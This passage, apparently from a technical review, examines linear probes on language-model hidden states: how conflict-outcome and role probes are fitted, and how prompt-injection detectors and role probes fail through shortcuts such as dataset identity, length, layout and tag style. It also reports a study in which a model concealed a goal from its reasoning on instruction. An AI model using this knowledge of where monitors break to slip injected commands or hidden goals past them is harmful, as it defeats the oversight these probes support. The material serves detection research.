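As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches the difference of means. The two methods are therefore the ends of one continuous family, which Sadeghi and Becker use to compare probing with steering. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, they found that the best direction for steering was closer to the mean-difference end than the best direction for probing.

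The worked example gives these values:

| λ | Accuracy | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 99.4% | 0.48 |
| 2.02 (the average variance) | 80% | 0.87 |
| very large | 73% | 1.00 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues set λ to 0.000001. Whether that is small depends on the scale of the model's hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B at the layers they studied, so they express λ as a multiple of that average. If other papers did this, published mass-mean results would be easier to compare.

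### Two-class logistic regression

Logistic regression models the probability of the outcome directly:

P(system followed | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A program searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ log P(observed outcome) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training trials and the last term penalises large weights. The method assumes only that the log odds are linear in h, so the classes need not be Gaussian. If they are Gaussian with equal covariance, the assumption holds, and with unlimited data logistic regression finds the mass-mean direction.

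With limited data, the two can differ widely. If a hyperplane separates the training trials perfectly, the loss without a penalty has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the nearest trials of opposite classes. A few unusual trials near the boundary can then determine the result, whereas the mass-mean direction depends on every trial through the class averages.

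The penalty probably matters for the conflict probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 5,000 trials, half with each outcome, using five-fold cross-validation, so each fit trained on 4,000 trials and was tested on the other 1,000. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. With fewer trials than entries, a hyperplane can almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training accuracy is then uninformative, and the penalty determines which of the many separating directions the fit returns.

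Marks and Tegmark warn that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the data has no confound. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature to reduce interference. Their mass-mean correction also tilts the direction, so they use it only for classifying data like the training set and use the plain difference in means to estimate the feature itself.

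### Multinomial logistic regression over five roles

For role probes, Ye and colleagues use multinomial logistic regression, which turns one weighted sum per role into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. The method assumes that the log odds between any two roles are linear in h. For user against tool, they are

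log [P(user | h) / P(tool | h)] = (w_user − w_tool) · h + (b_user − b_tool)

Adding the same vector to all five sets of weights changes nothing, so w_user alone is not "the user direction".

At each layer, Ye and colleagues choose the penalty with a grid search over values from 0.0001 to 1,000. A grid search fits the probe once at each value and keeps the value that performs best, ideally on held-out text. With too weak a penalty, the probe may fit quirks of the 250 passages. The dataset has over a million tokens, but neighbouring tokens have much in common, so it contains less information than a million independent tokens would. Too strong a penalty moves all the role scores towards the base rate, which is 0.2 for five equally common roles.

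Role scores also depend on which roles the probe includes. Suppose the weighted sums for a token are 2 for user, 2 for reasoning and 1 for tool. The token's Userness is then 0.42. Without the reasoning role it would be 0.73, even with the same hidden state and the same weights for the other roles. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the probes cover the same roles.

### Three methods on the same conflicts

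Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted all three two-class methods to their conflict trials. The table shows the peak balanced accuracy for each, with layer numbers where they give them:

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Position of the mass-mean peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 (layer 14) | 0.92 (layer 20) | 0.97 (layer 26) | last prompt token |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 (layer 19) | last generated token |
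| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 (layer 15) | first generated token |

The order is the same in all three models and matches the worked example. The gap of 16 to 21 points between the difference of means and the mass-mean direction suggests that much of the variation in these hidden states is unrelated to the outcome. A baseline of 0.5 is too low for these accuracies, because on Llama-3.1-8B a classifier whose only input is which rules and styles a prompt contains reaches 0.80.

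The fitted directions have little in common. These are the mean absolute cosines at the last prompt token, which for Llama-3.1-8B are averages across layers:

| Model | Difference of means and mass-mean | Difference of means and logistic regression | Mass-mean and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.367 |

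Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.022 is barely above chance. This doesn't show that the model has several unrelated signals for the outcome, because one mean difference and one covariance matrix can produce two very different directions. In the worked example, the two directions were 62 degrees apart when the largest variance was 100 times the smallest. A cosine of 0.022 requires a ratio above 8,000, which is plausible for a hidden state with thousands of entries. The mass-mean and logistic regression directions are closer to each other because both methods discount noisy directions.

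The three probes have different boundaries and misclassify different numbers of trials, so a phrase such as "the conflict direction" is incomplete without the fitting method. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three directions as distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane, but this can't be literally true, because a hyperplane has only one normal direction, apart from its sign.

### Choosing a layer

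Researchers commonly either fix a layer in advance, usually near the middle, or fit a probe at every layer and pick the best. Ye and colleagues report results for the middle layer by default, citing evidence that hidden states there tend to carry the most meaning, but they also examine the other layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way through each model before running their experiments. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in all three models. This suggests that a middle layer is often a safe choice for a probe, though none of their concepts concerned roles.

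Picking the best layer on the same trials used to measure its accuracy slightly inflates that accuracy. The bias is probably well under one percentage point with thousands of test trials, but could reach two or three points with a few hundred. Measuring the final accuracy on a separate set of trials removes this bias.

Zeng fitted a multinomial probe for his three answer labels at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Within each layer, he tried the output of the attention component, the output of the feed-forward network (MLP), and the hidden state after both. Accuracy differed little between these three places. It rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 and fell slightly after its peak. The probe could decode conflicts between system and user at earlier layers than conflicts between social ranks. Zeng takes the early rise to mean that the model forms its decision quickly,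 and suggests that later layers make the signal less clear as they prepare the answer.

The peaks reported by Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't show the same early plateau. In the same model, their mass-mean probe was most accurate at layer 26 and their logistic regression at layer 20. The prompts, classes and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other. The layer where a curve peaks depends on the probe as well as the model, and doesn't show where the model makes its decision.

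The height of Zeng's curves is also harder to interpret than their shape. They all exceed 0.89, but they show micro-averaged AUROC, which pools the scores for all three classes. If the classes differ in size, a probe can score well without using the hidden state. Suppose 80% of answers follow the lower-ranked constraint and 10% fall in each of the other classes. A probe that gave every prompt the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.85. Zeng reports that his classes are imbalanced, so the curves should be compared with the score of a constant probe like this one, not with 0.5.

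Zeng compared the weights of probes on the layer 12 MLP output across different kinds of conflict. For the class in which the higher-ranked constraint wins, the system–user weights had cosines near zero or slightly negative with the weights from all three social conflicts. The weights from the social conflicts were more similar to one another. The pattern was similar when the lower-ranked constraint won, but for the "neither" class the system–user weights had small positive cosines with the others.

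Zeng concludes that the model handles the two kinds of conflict in separate subspaces. The evidence is stronger than a single low cosine because the same method did find similarity among the social conflicts. However, multinomial weights depend on the scatter within classes as well as the differences between them, and moving a constraint from the user message to the system message could easily change that scatter. Applying the system–user probe to social conflicts, and vice versa, would be a more direct test. If the two kinds of conflict share an outcome signal, the transferred probe should beat the constant one even when the cosines are low.

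### Choosing a token position

A hidden state can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones, so the position limits what a probe can be said to predict. At the end of the system message, the user's rule has not yet appeared. By the last prompt token, both instructions have appeared, but none of the answer has. Any token the model then generates may reveal the outcome. For example, if one instruction requires "Hello" and the other "Greetings", the greeting shows which one the model followed.

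In the accuracy table, the peaks of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b come from generated tokens, so they partly reflect an answer that is already under way or complete. Only the 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B measures prediction before the answer begins.

On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained mass-mean probes at one position and tested them at another. Probes trained at the end of the system message and tested elsewhere, or the reverse, scored between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. But probes both trained and tested at the end of the system message did well. The model hasn't read the user's message at that point, so these probes must be predicting the outcome from facts about the system message, such as which rule it contains, rather than detecting how the model resolves the conflict.

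Zeng and Balp-Straffon et al. both use the last prompt token for their main analyses. This helps in chat models because the template usually ends with a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the token is the same in every prompt and the probe can't learn from its identity. Marks and Tegmark first read hidden states at the final word of true and false statements. The largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, such as whether it was "China", so they switched to the punctuation mark after it.

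They had chosen that region of the prompt by patching, which meant replacing individual hidden states from a false statement with those from a true one and measuring how much the model's true-or-false answer changed. Three groups of hidden states mattered: those over the word that made the statement true or false, those over the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They studied the group over the end of the statement. Patching finds hidden states that affect the model's output, whereas comparing probe accuracy across layers and positions shows only where information is easy to extract.

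Scoring only the final token is of little use for role probes, because a web page and the command hidden in it may have different role scores. Ye and colleagues instead average the token scores over the passage of interest. That average can hide a change partway through, so they also plot the scores token by token.

### Fitting and testing one ordered axis

None of these methods assumes that the roles are ordered, so fitting a single axis from tool to user to system text requires a separate model.

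An ordinal probit model is one way to fit it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses such a model for ratings on a scale, which it treats as a hidden score cut into bands by thresholds. For roles, the score would be w · h, with thresholds t₁ < t₂:

P(tool) = Φ(t₁ − w · h)

P(user) = Φ(t₂ − w · h) − Φ(t₁ − w · h)

P(system) = 1 − Φ(t₂ − w · h)

With thresholds at 0 and 2, a token with a score of 1 has probabilities of 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. At a score of 3, the system probability is 0.84.

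The natural comparison for the ordered model is a multinomial probe on the same three roles, which can use more than one direction. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) states that Fisher's method yields at most one fewer direction than there are classes. Three roles can therefore need two directions, and five roles can need four. If one axis is enough, the ordered model should predict the roles of held-out text about as well as the multinomial probe. A fair comparison would use the same neutral passages under every tag, measure the log probability of the correct role, and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole passages, because tokens from one passage are not independent.

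Finding a direction that puts the roles in the right order isn't enough, because if the three means don't lie on a line, there is a direction for every possible order. Suppose the system mean is at (0, 0), the user mean at (4, 0) and the tool mean at (2, 3). Their dot products with (−0.25, −0.5) are 0, −1 and −2, which matches the official ranking of system, user, tool. Their dot products with (−0.25, 0.5) are 0, −1 and 1, which ranks tool output highest.

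The distance of the user mean from the line through the tool and system means helps test whether the three roles lie on a single axis. It is close to zero if they do, and 87% of the distance between the tool and system means if all three means are equally far apart. Checking only that the user mean projects between the other two is less informative, because when the means are equally far apart, each one projects exactly halfway between the other two, and any of the three roles would pass as the middle one.

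Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives a similar check. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the mean hidden state for each value of an ordered quantity. For roles, a first component that captured nearly all the variation between the means would support a single axis, but the first component captures 50% even when three means are equally far apart. According to the paper, a high share also isn't sufficient, because individual tokens can lie far from a line through the means.

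To show that a single well-fitting axis represents authority, researchers would need to check that it predicts which role wins when any two conflict, including pairs left out of the fitting. They could also compare Gemma-4-31B, which usually obeys the system message, with Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely does. If the same order of roles appeared equally clearly in both models, it would be a poor explanation of their behaviour.

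No published study appears to have fitted and tested such an axis for roles. Ye and colleagues treat the five roles as unordered classes, and the probes from Zeng and from Balp-Straffon and colleagues predict outcomes instead of roles. The nearest parallels are studies of other ordered labels. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained unconstrained multi-class probes on models that rate images, and found rank correlations of 0.756 to 0.938 between the predicted and true labels when the prompt described the scale. The same measure would not show whether the model represents roles in order, because a probe that classified every token correctly would have a rank correlation of 1 with any order of the roles.

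## Ruling out shortcuts in labels and prompts

A probe that predicts the outcome of a conflict from hidden states may be detecting how the model resolved the conflict, or a simpler fact about the prompt, such as which two rules it contains. Researchers can test for the second possibility by predicting the outcome without the hidden states, or by changing the prompts or labels and checking how the probe's accuracy changes.

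### Control tasks and permuted labels

Such checks come from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs uses grammatical information in the hidden states or just recognises each word and has memorised its label. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

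On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence that the hidden states represent grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which may make the control trivially easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe looked the least selective on a control task, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is useful for comparing similar probes, but it doesn't measure how much a hidden state represents.

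The simplest version of this check for conflict-outcome probes is to shuffle the labels across all trials. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this three times on Llama-3.1-8B, and balanced accuracy on held-out trials fell from 0.97 to between 0.494 and 0.498, which is chance level. This shows that the 0.97 doesn't come from memorising the training labels.

But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so a probe that relies entirely on a shortcut will pass this check. A better control shuffles labels only among trials with the same value of the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. With labels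 shuffled only within each position, the real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The same method would work for the conflict data. Researchers could shuffle outcomes only among trials with the same pair of rules, assignment of rules to messages and two prompt styles. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which kinds of prompt make the model more likely to follow the system message, but not why outcomes differ between trials of the same kind.

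### What the prompt predicts without a probe

Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured the same problem with a metadata baseline, a logistic regression that uses no hidden states, only the identity of the rule pair, the system style, the user style, and which rule is in the system message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline reached a balanced accuracy of 0.800. The probe reached 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above the baseline.

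The baseline does this well because compliance varies greatly between pairs of rules. Suppose half the trials come from pairs where the model follows the system instruction 80% of the time, and half from pairs where it does so 20% of the time. Guessing the more common outcome for each pair is then right 80% of the time, without any information about how the model resolved a particular conflict.

A gain of 17 points is still substantial, since the probe makes about 85% fewer errors than the baseline. However, the baseline is probably too weak. It adds separate contributions from the pair and the assignment, so it can't capture an assignment effect that differs between pairs. Suppose a model always writes in English with normal capitalisation, whatever its instructions. One pair sets English against Spanish, and another sets capital letters against normal capitalisation. With the first rule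 of each pair in the system message, the output matches the system message on language but not on capitalisation. Swapping the rules within each pair reverses both results.

An additive baseline can get at most three of these four cases right, while a lookup table would get all four. A hidden state could easily represent the combination of rule and message in a form that a linear probe can read. The 17 points are therefore best treated as an upper estimate of what the probe adds. A baseline with a separate term for each of the 82 combinations of pair and assignment would be fairer.

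For Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the metadata baselines are 0.750 and 0.770, and the reported gains are 20 and 16 points. These gains are harder to interpret because both peaks come from generated tokens, so a fair baseline would also use the words generated so far.

A text baseline requires no list of suspected cues. It is usually a classifier trained on word counts, with TF-IDF weighting to give rare words more influence. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied one to responses that flatter or agree with the user. On Gemma-3-12B, the baseline's AUROC was within 0.01 to 0.03 of the hidden-state probe's, so the probe may have relied mostly on wording. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03 to 0.08.

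Other probes beat text baselines more clearly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) looked for unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a text baseline caught between 7% and 56% of these items and a probe caught between 29% and 81%, leading by at least 21.6 points each time. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene beat the text baseline modestly before the model had reasoned and by much more afterwards. A text baseline is therefore especially important for a probe at the last prompt token, like the one on Llama-3.1-8B, because that token comes before any reasoning.

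No baseline can prove that the prompt lacks the information a probe finds, because the model computes its hidden states from the prompt. When a probe outperforms a baseline, this shows only that the model's processing has made the outcome easier to predict than it was from the text features the baseline used.

### Transfer across positions and categories

If a model had one general direction for "the system wins", a probe fitted to conflicts over language should also work on conflicts over formatting. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this on two models by training mass-mean probes on one category of constraint and testing them on the others:

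| Balanced accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, mean | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Different category, mean | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Different category, range | 0.39–0.60 | 0.42–0.67 |

Average transfer is no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, while on gpt-oss-20b about 40% of the above-chance accuracy remains. These results count against the idea that the probes found a single general direction for precedence. A score of 0.39 is worse than guessing, which suggests that a cue for "system wins" in one category can indicate "user wins" in another.

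The scores within a category are also far below the two models' scores of 0.95 and 0.93 on all conflicts together. Part of the pooled accuracy could come from detecting which kinds of conflict favour the system. The category probes probably also had fewer training examples, and the mass-mean method is unreliable when trials are few compared with the thousands of entries in a hidden state.

Transfer to or from the end of the system message was also near chance, at 0.47 to 0.53 on both models. The user's rule hasn't appeared at that point, so this result shows only that one label can have different linear cues at different positions. It is weak evidence about whether a general direction exists after both instructions have appeared.

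Balanced accuracy can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose system-following trials project to 1 and user-following trials to −1 at one position, with the threshold at 0. If every projection is 10 higher at another position, the values become 11 and −1 + 10 = 9. The old threshold then labels every trial as system-following and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5, even though the direction still ranks the trials perfectly. Reporting AUROC as well would distinguish a shift in the projections from a direction that no longer separates the trials. Such a shift can't explain scores well below 0.5, though, since labelling every trial the same way gives exactly 0.5.

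A probe trained on a single category may also learn a signal specific to that category instead of one that all categories share. Training on all categories but one, then testing on the one left out, is a better way to check whether a shared signal exists. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this for probes that detect errors, training on four types of error and testing on the fifth. It also keeps all versions of a problem in either the training data or the test data, so that near-duplicates can't appear in both.

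Balp-Straffon and colleagues instead split their logistic regression trials into folds with balanced outcomes, so the same rules could appear in both training and testing. High accuracy under that split shows that the probe works on new prompts about rules it was trained on. Training on 40 of the 41 pairs of rules and testing on the remaining pair would show whether it works on new rules.

### Dataset identity

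Detectors of malicious prompts often face a similar problem, because their training sets combine many public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets covering prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe could therefore label many prompts correctly by recognising their source, for example by learning that text formatted like a company email is benign.

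Ordinary cross-validation tests a probe on new prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
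| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The probe detected 98.9% of attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool output, when that dataset was left out of training. The equivalent probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, despite a cross-validation score of 0.998.

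A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and with 96.6% accuracy from features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from them. This doesn't prove that the attack probe uses information about the source. When Fomin removed 14 features that appeared to be dataset shortcuts, AUROC changed by 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

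Other causes are plausible. A new dataset may contain attacks unlike any in training, or it may shift the scores so that the old threshold no longer fits. Fomin did find that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. Such shifts can also lower the pooled AUROC, which is calculated from a single ranking of scores from probes trained on different data.

Fomin tried to remove dataset information from the hidden states by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets probably overlap with those that help detect attacks.

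The role probes from Ye and colleagues can't rely on a passage's source to identify its role, because every passage appears under every tag. A leave-one-dataset-out test would still help check whether the probes work on other kinds of text.

### Length, layout and position

Attacks can differ from clean prompts in length or appearance as well as in source. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied this on recorded web-browsing tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. In one kind of attack, a banner with a malicious instruction appeared on the screenshot. A linear probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

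The researchers then kept the banner's position, font and colour but changed its content. The same probe, without retraining, compared each new banner with the malicious one:

| Content of the banner | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Blank coloured rectangle | 0.990 |

The probe easily distinguished the malicious banner from a blank rectangle but not from scrambled text, so it had apparently learned to detect text in a banner. It may also be somewhat sensitive to meaning, since it scored 0.718 against harmless instructions, but that test used only five of them. The test set had only 20 browsing tasks, and the 95% interval for scrambled text runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between malicious and scrambled text. The probe also passed a shuffled-label check,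 with a test AUROC of 0.492.

Li and colleagues tested the probe on attacks that added text to the page or to a tool's output. They compared it with a classifier that used only four numbers: the step's place in the task, the number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. The probe scored 0.705 on page text and 0.771 on tool output, while the classifier scored 1.000 on both.

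That perfect score is an artefact of how the data were built. The difference in length is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one, and a real monitor would have no clean version to compare with. Length alone could therefore solve the task, but this does not show that the probe used it. A more direct test compared malicious text with harmless text of roughly equal length. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.355 and 0.362, so it usually scored the harmless text higher.

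Template-matched controls are benign prompts with the same layout as the attacks, so a detector can't use layout to tell them apart. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares five detectors on two models using 1,000 of these controls, each with a trusted task followed by a section headed "External content". Overall AUROC ranged from 0.683 to 0.935, and the headings alone can't explain any of this performance. However, the printed benign examples, an API request and a passage of labour law, contain no commands to the model, so a detector could still succeed by recognising commands in general. Benign prompts with harmless instructions in the same place would be a stricter control.

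Position is a further problem for role probes because the language model itself may use it to infer role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow the system message and treat user text only as data, but the model partly learned to give authority to whatever came first. When they inserted harmless general instructions before the key system instruction, accuracy on a password-checking task fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers that the model assigns to tokens also made it follow the system instruction less reliably.

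A probe might give early text a high system score because it learned position from its own training data, or because the model confuses position with role and the probe reads this accurately. Ye and colleagues rule out the first explanation by matching starting positions in their training data. If researchers then move a passage while keeping its tag and the system score changes, they can more confidently attribute the change to the model.

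### Checking a direction's name

A direction can pass all these checks and still have the wrong name, because researchers usually name it after the contrast they used to find it, and that contrast may include differences they didn't intend.

Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) looked for a direction that represents hiding a goal in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*. They gave the reasoning model MiniMax-M2.5 pairs of system prompts that contained the same goal. One prompt in each pair also told the model not to refer to its instructions in its reasoning. They averaged the difference in hidden states over 40 pairs with harmless goals and 40 with harmful ones, which gave a direction that would naturally be called "hide the goal".

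To check it, they projected the direction onto the model's vocabulary, a method called the logit lens. The model has an output vector u for each token t and normally multiplies these vectors with its final hidden state to score possible next tokens. The logit lens uses the direction d in place of the hidden state:

score(t) = uₜ · d

The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the direction would favour or suppress if it acted directly on the output. From about layer 30 of 62, subtracting the direction favoured tokens such as "System" and Chinese words for following instructions strictly. Tokens related to the goals didn't stand out. Shi and colleagues concluded that the direction meant "do not reference the system prompt".

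The model's behaviour supported the direction's new name. Given a full hiding prompt, the model normally concealed its goal. When the researchers subtracted the direction while the model ran, it recited both the goal and the rest of its instructions. Subtracting a direction specific to the goal should have had a narrower effect.

The first name was wrong, probably because the prompts in each training pair differed only in the ban on phrases such as "based on my instructions" and "system prompt". The pairs therefore contrasted mentioning instructions with not mentioning them, whatever the goal. Some of the tokens may reflect the wording of the ban, which could be tested with a differently worded ban.

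Other checks confirmed that the direction was stable. Directions computed from two halves of the same dataset had cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.88, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This stability doesn't show that the direction represents what it is named for, because a flawed contrast will produce the same misleading direction every time.

In earlier layers of MiniMax-M2.5, the logit lens gave top tokens with no coherent theme, and it may miss directions that affect the output only through later layers. It would still be a quick check on the conflict directions. If the top tokens for the "system wins" direction were "JSON" and "Hola", the direction would probably concern particular rules. Researchers should first multiply a mass-mean direction by the covariance to recover the difference between the class means.

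| Shortcut | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised trials | High accuracy on training data only | Permuted labels, scored on held-out trials |
| Rule pair, style or assignment | These facts alone predict most outcomes | Metadata baseline; labels shuffled within groups |
| Wording | A word-count classifier nearly matches the probe | Text baseline |
| Cue specific to a category or position | Near-chance accuracy elsewhere | Transfer tests, with AUROC |
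| Dataset identity | Accuracy drops on a new source | Leave-one-dataset-out test |
| Length or layout | Harmless text of the same form scores as high | Length-only classifier; template-matched controls |
| Side effect of the contrast | Top tokens don't fit the direction's name | Vocabulary projection, then steering |

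## Reading roles when tags and style disagree

Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on identical text under every tag, so the probes never learned what user or tool text usually looks like. They respond to style anyway. On gpt-oss-20b, text written like the model's reasoning gets almost the same CoTness inside reasoning tags, inside user tags, and with no tags.

### Two validity criteria

Ye and colleagues accept a role probe only if it is highly accurate on held-out neutral text and transfers to real conversations with their correct tags. A probe with low accuracy on the held-out text has either overfitted its training passages or picked up no usable information about the tag from the words after it.

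For the second check, Ye and colleagues add the special token that normally opens an input and the model's default system prompt, if it has one, so that the conversation looks as it would in ordinary use.

Ye and colleagues set no numerical pass mark for either check, but they report that all the probes in their later experiments passed both for the roles they tested. Not every model allows a good probe for every role. Their write-up notes that user and assistant text were easy to separate linearly in every model they tried, but reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. All the roles were unusually easy to separate in gpt-oss-20b, the model used for the detailed results on CoTness.

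Tags and style agree in ordinary conversations, so researchers have to make them disagree to find out which matters more.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

In the test conversation, a user asks for basic advice on growing tomatoes, then asks whether a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant indoors or outdoors. Before each answer, gpt-oss-20b produced reasoning in a clipped style, such as "Use friendly tone and mention growing in containers or garden beds."

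Ye and colleagues ran three versions of this conversation through the model. One had the correct tags, one had none, and one had the whole conversation inside a single pair of user tags. They applied the probe to the middle layer, scored every token except the tags, and averaged the scores by the role each token originally had:

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
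| Reasoning-style text, CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User-style text, Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant-style text, Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, CoTness averaged only 3% on the user's text and 5% on the assistant's, so the probe separated the roles well. Removing the tags barely changed the scores. If the probe had been responding only to tags, the scores should have moved to about 25%, which is chance level for four roles.

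The version with false tags imitates an attack in which a user's message contains fake reasoning. All of its text officially belongs to the user, but Userness averaged only 2% on the reasoning-style text and 1% on the assistant-style text.

The rise in Userness from 74% to 82% is odd, because the user's text has user tags in both versions. The first user message follows the same tokens in both, so its hidden states should be identical, and the whole rise must come from the second message. That message scored higher without its own user tag directly before it. This is only one message, but it suggests that the nearest tag doesn't have a simple effect on a text's score.

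### Four models and 200 conversations

Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took user messages from 200 conversations in two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat, and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's style rather than a person's or another model's.

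This time they put the entire conversation inside tool tags. An agent faces a similar mismatch when a web page contains a command that sounds like a user's. These are the middle-layer scores for user-style text:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
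| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined the score, Toolness would have been close to 100% in the last column. Assistant-style text was even less affected by the false tags:

| Model | Assistantness, assistant tags | Assistantness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.8% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.8% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
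| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.7% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

One plausible reason is that users write in many different ways, while a model's answers sound much alike.

The tags do have an effect, which is easier to see in ratios than in percentages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, user-style text has about 20 times as much Userness as Toolness in user tags (83.6/4.1) but only about 4 times as much in tool tags (75.7/19.5). The ratio falls from 17 to 4 on Nemotron and from 23 to 8 on gpt-oss-120b. On gpt-oss-20b it falls by a factor of at least 200, which is only a lower bound because Toolness in user tags rounds to zero. These are ratios of averages, so they describe individual tokens only roughly. Still, the tag shifts the odds toward the tagged role, though not enough to outweigh the style, so Ye and colleagues overstate the result when they say of the gardening conversation that the model ignores the tag.

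The first validity check supports this interpretation. The probe passed by classifying neutral web text inside tool tags as tool text, so a tag can determine the score when the style of the text doesn't suggest a particular role.

Wrapping a whole conversation in tool tags is also an extreme case, because each token follows a long stretch of conversational text. A real injection is usually a short command surrounded by the text of a web page. Ye and colleagues measured 100 such cases on gpt-oss-20b and found that the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, a much smaller gap than the 88% to 9% in the conversation test.

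Owain Mogford repeated the main experiments on a single consumer graphics card. His results, reported in *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, matched the originals in direction but not in size.

### What the probe responds to in a style

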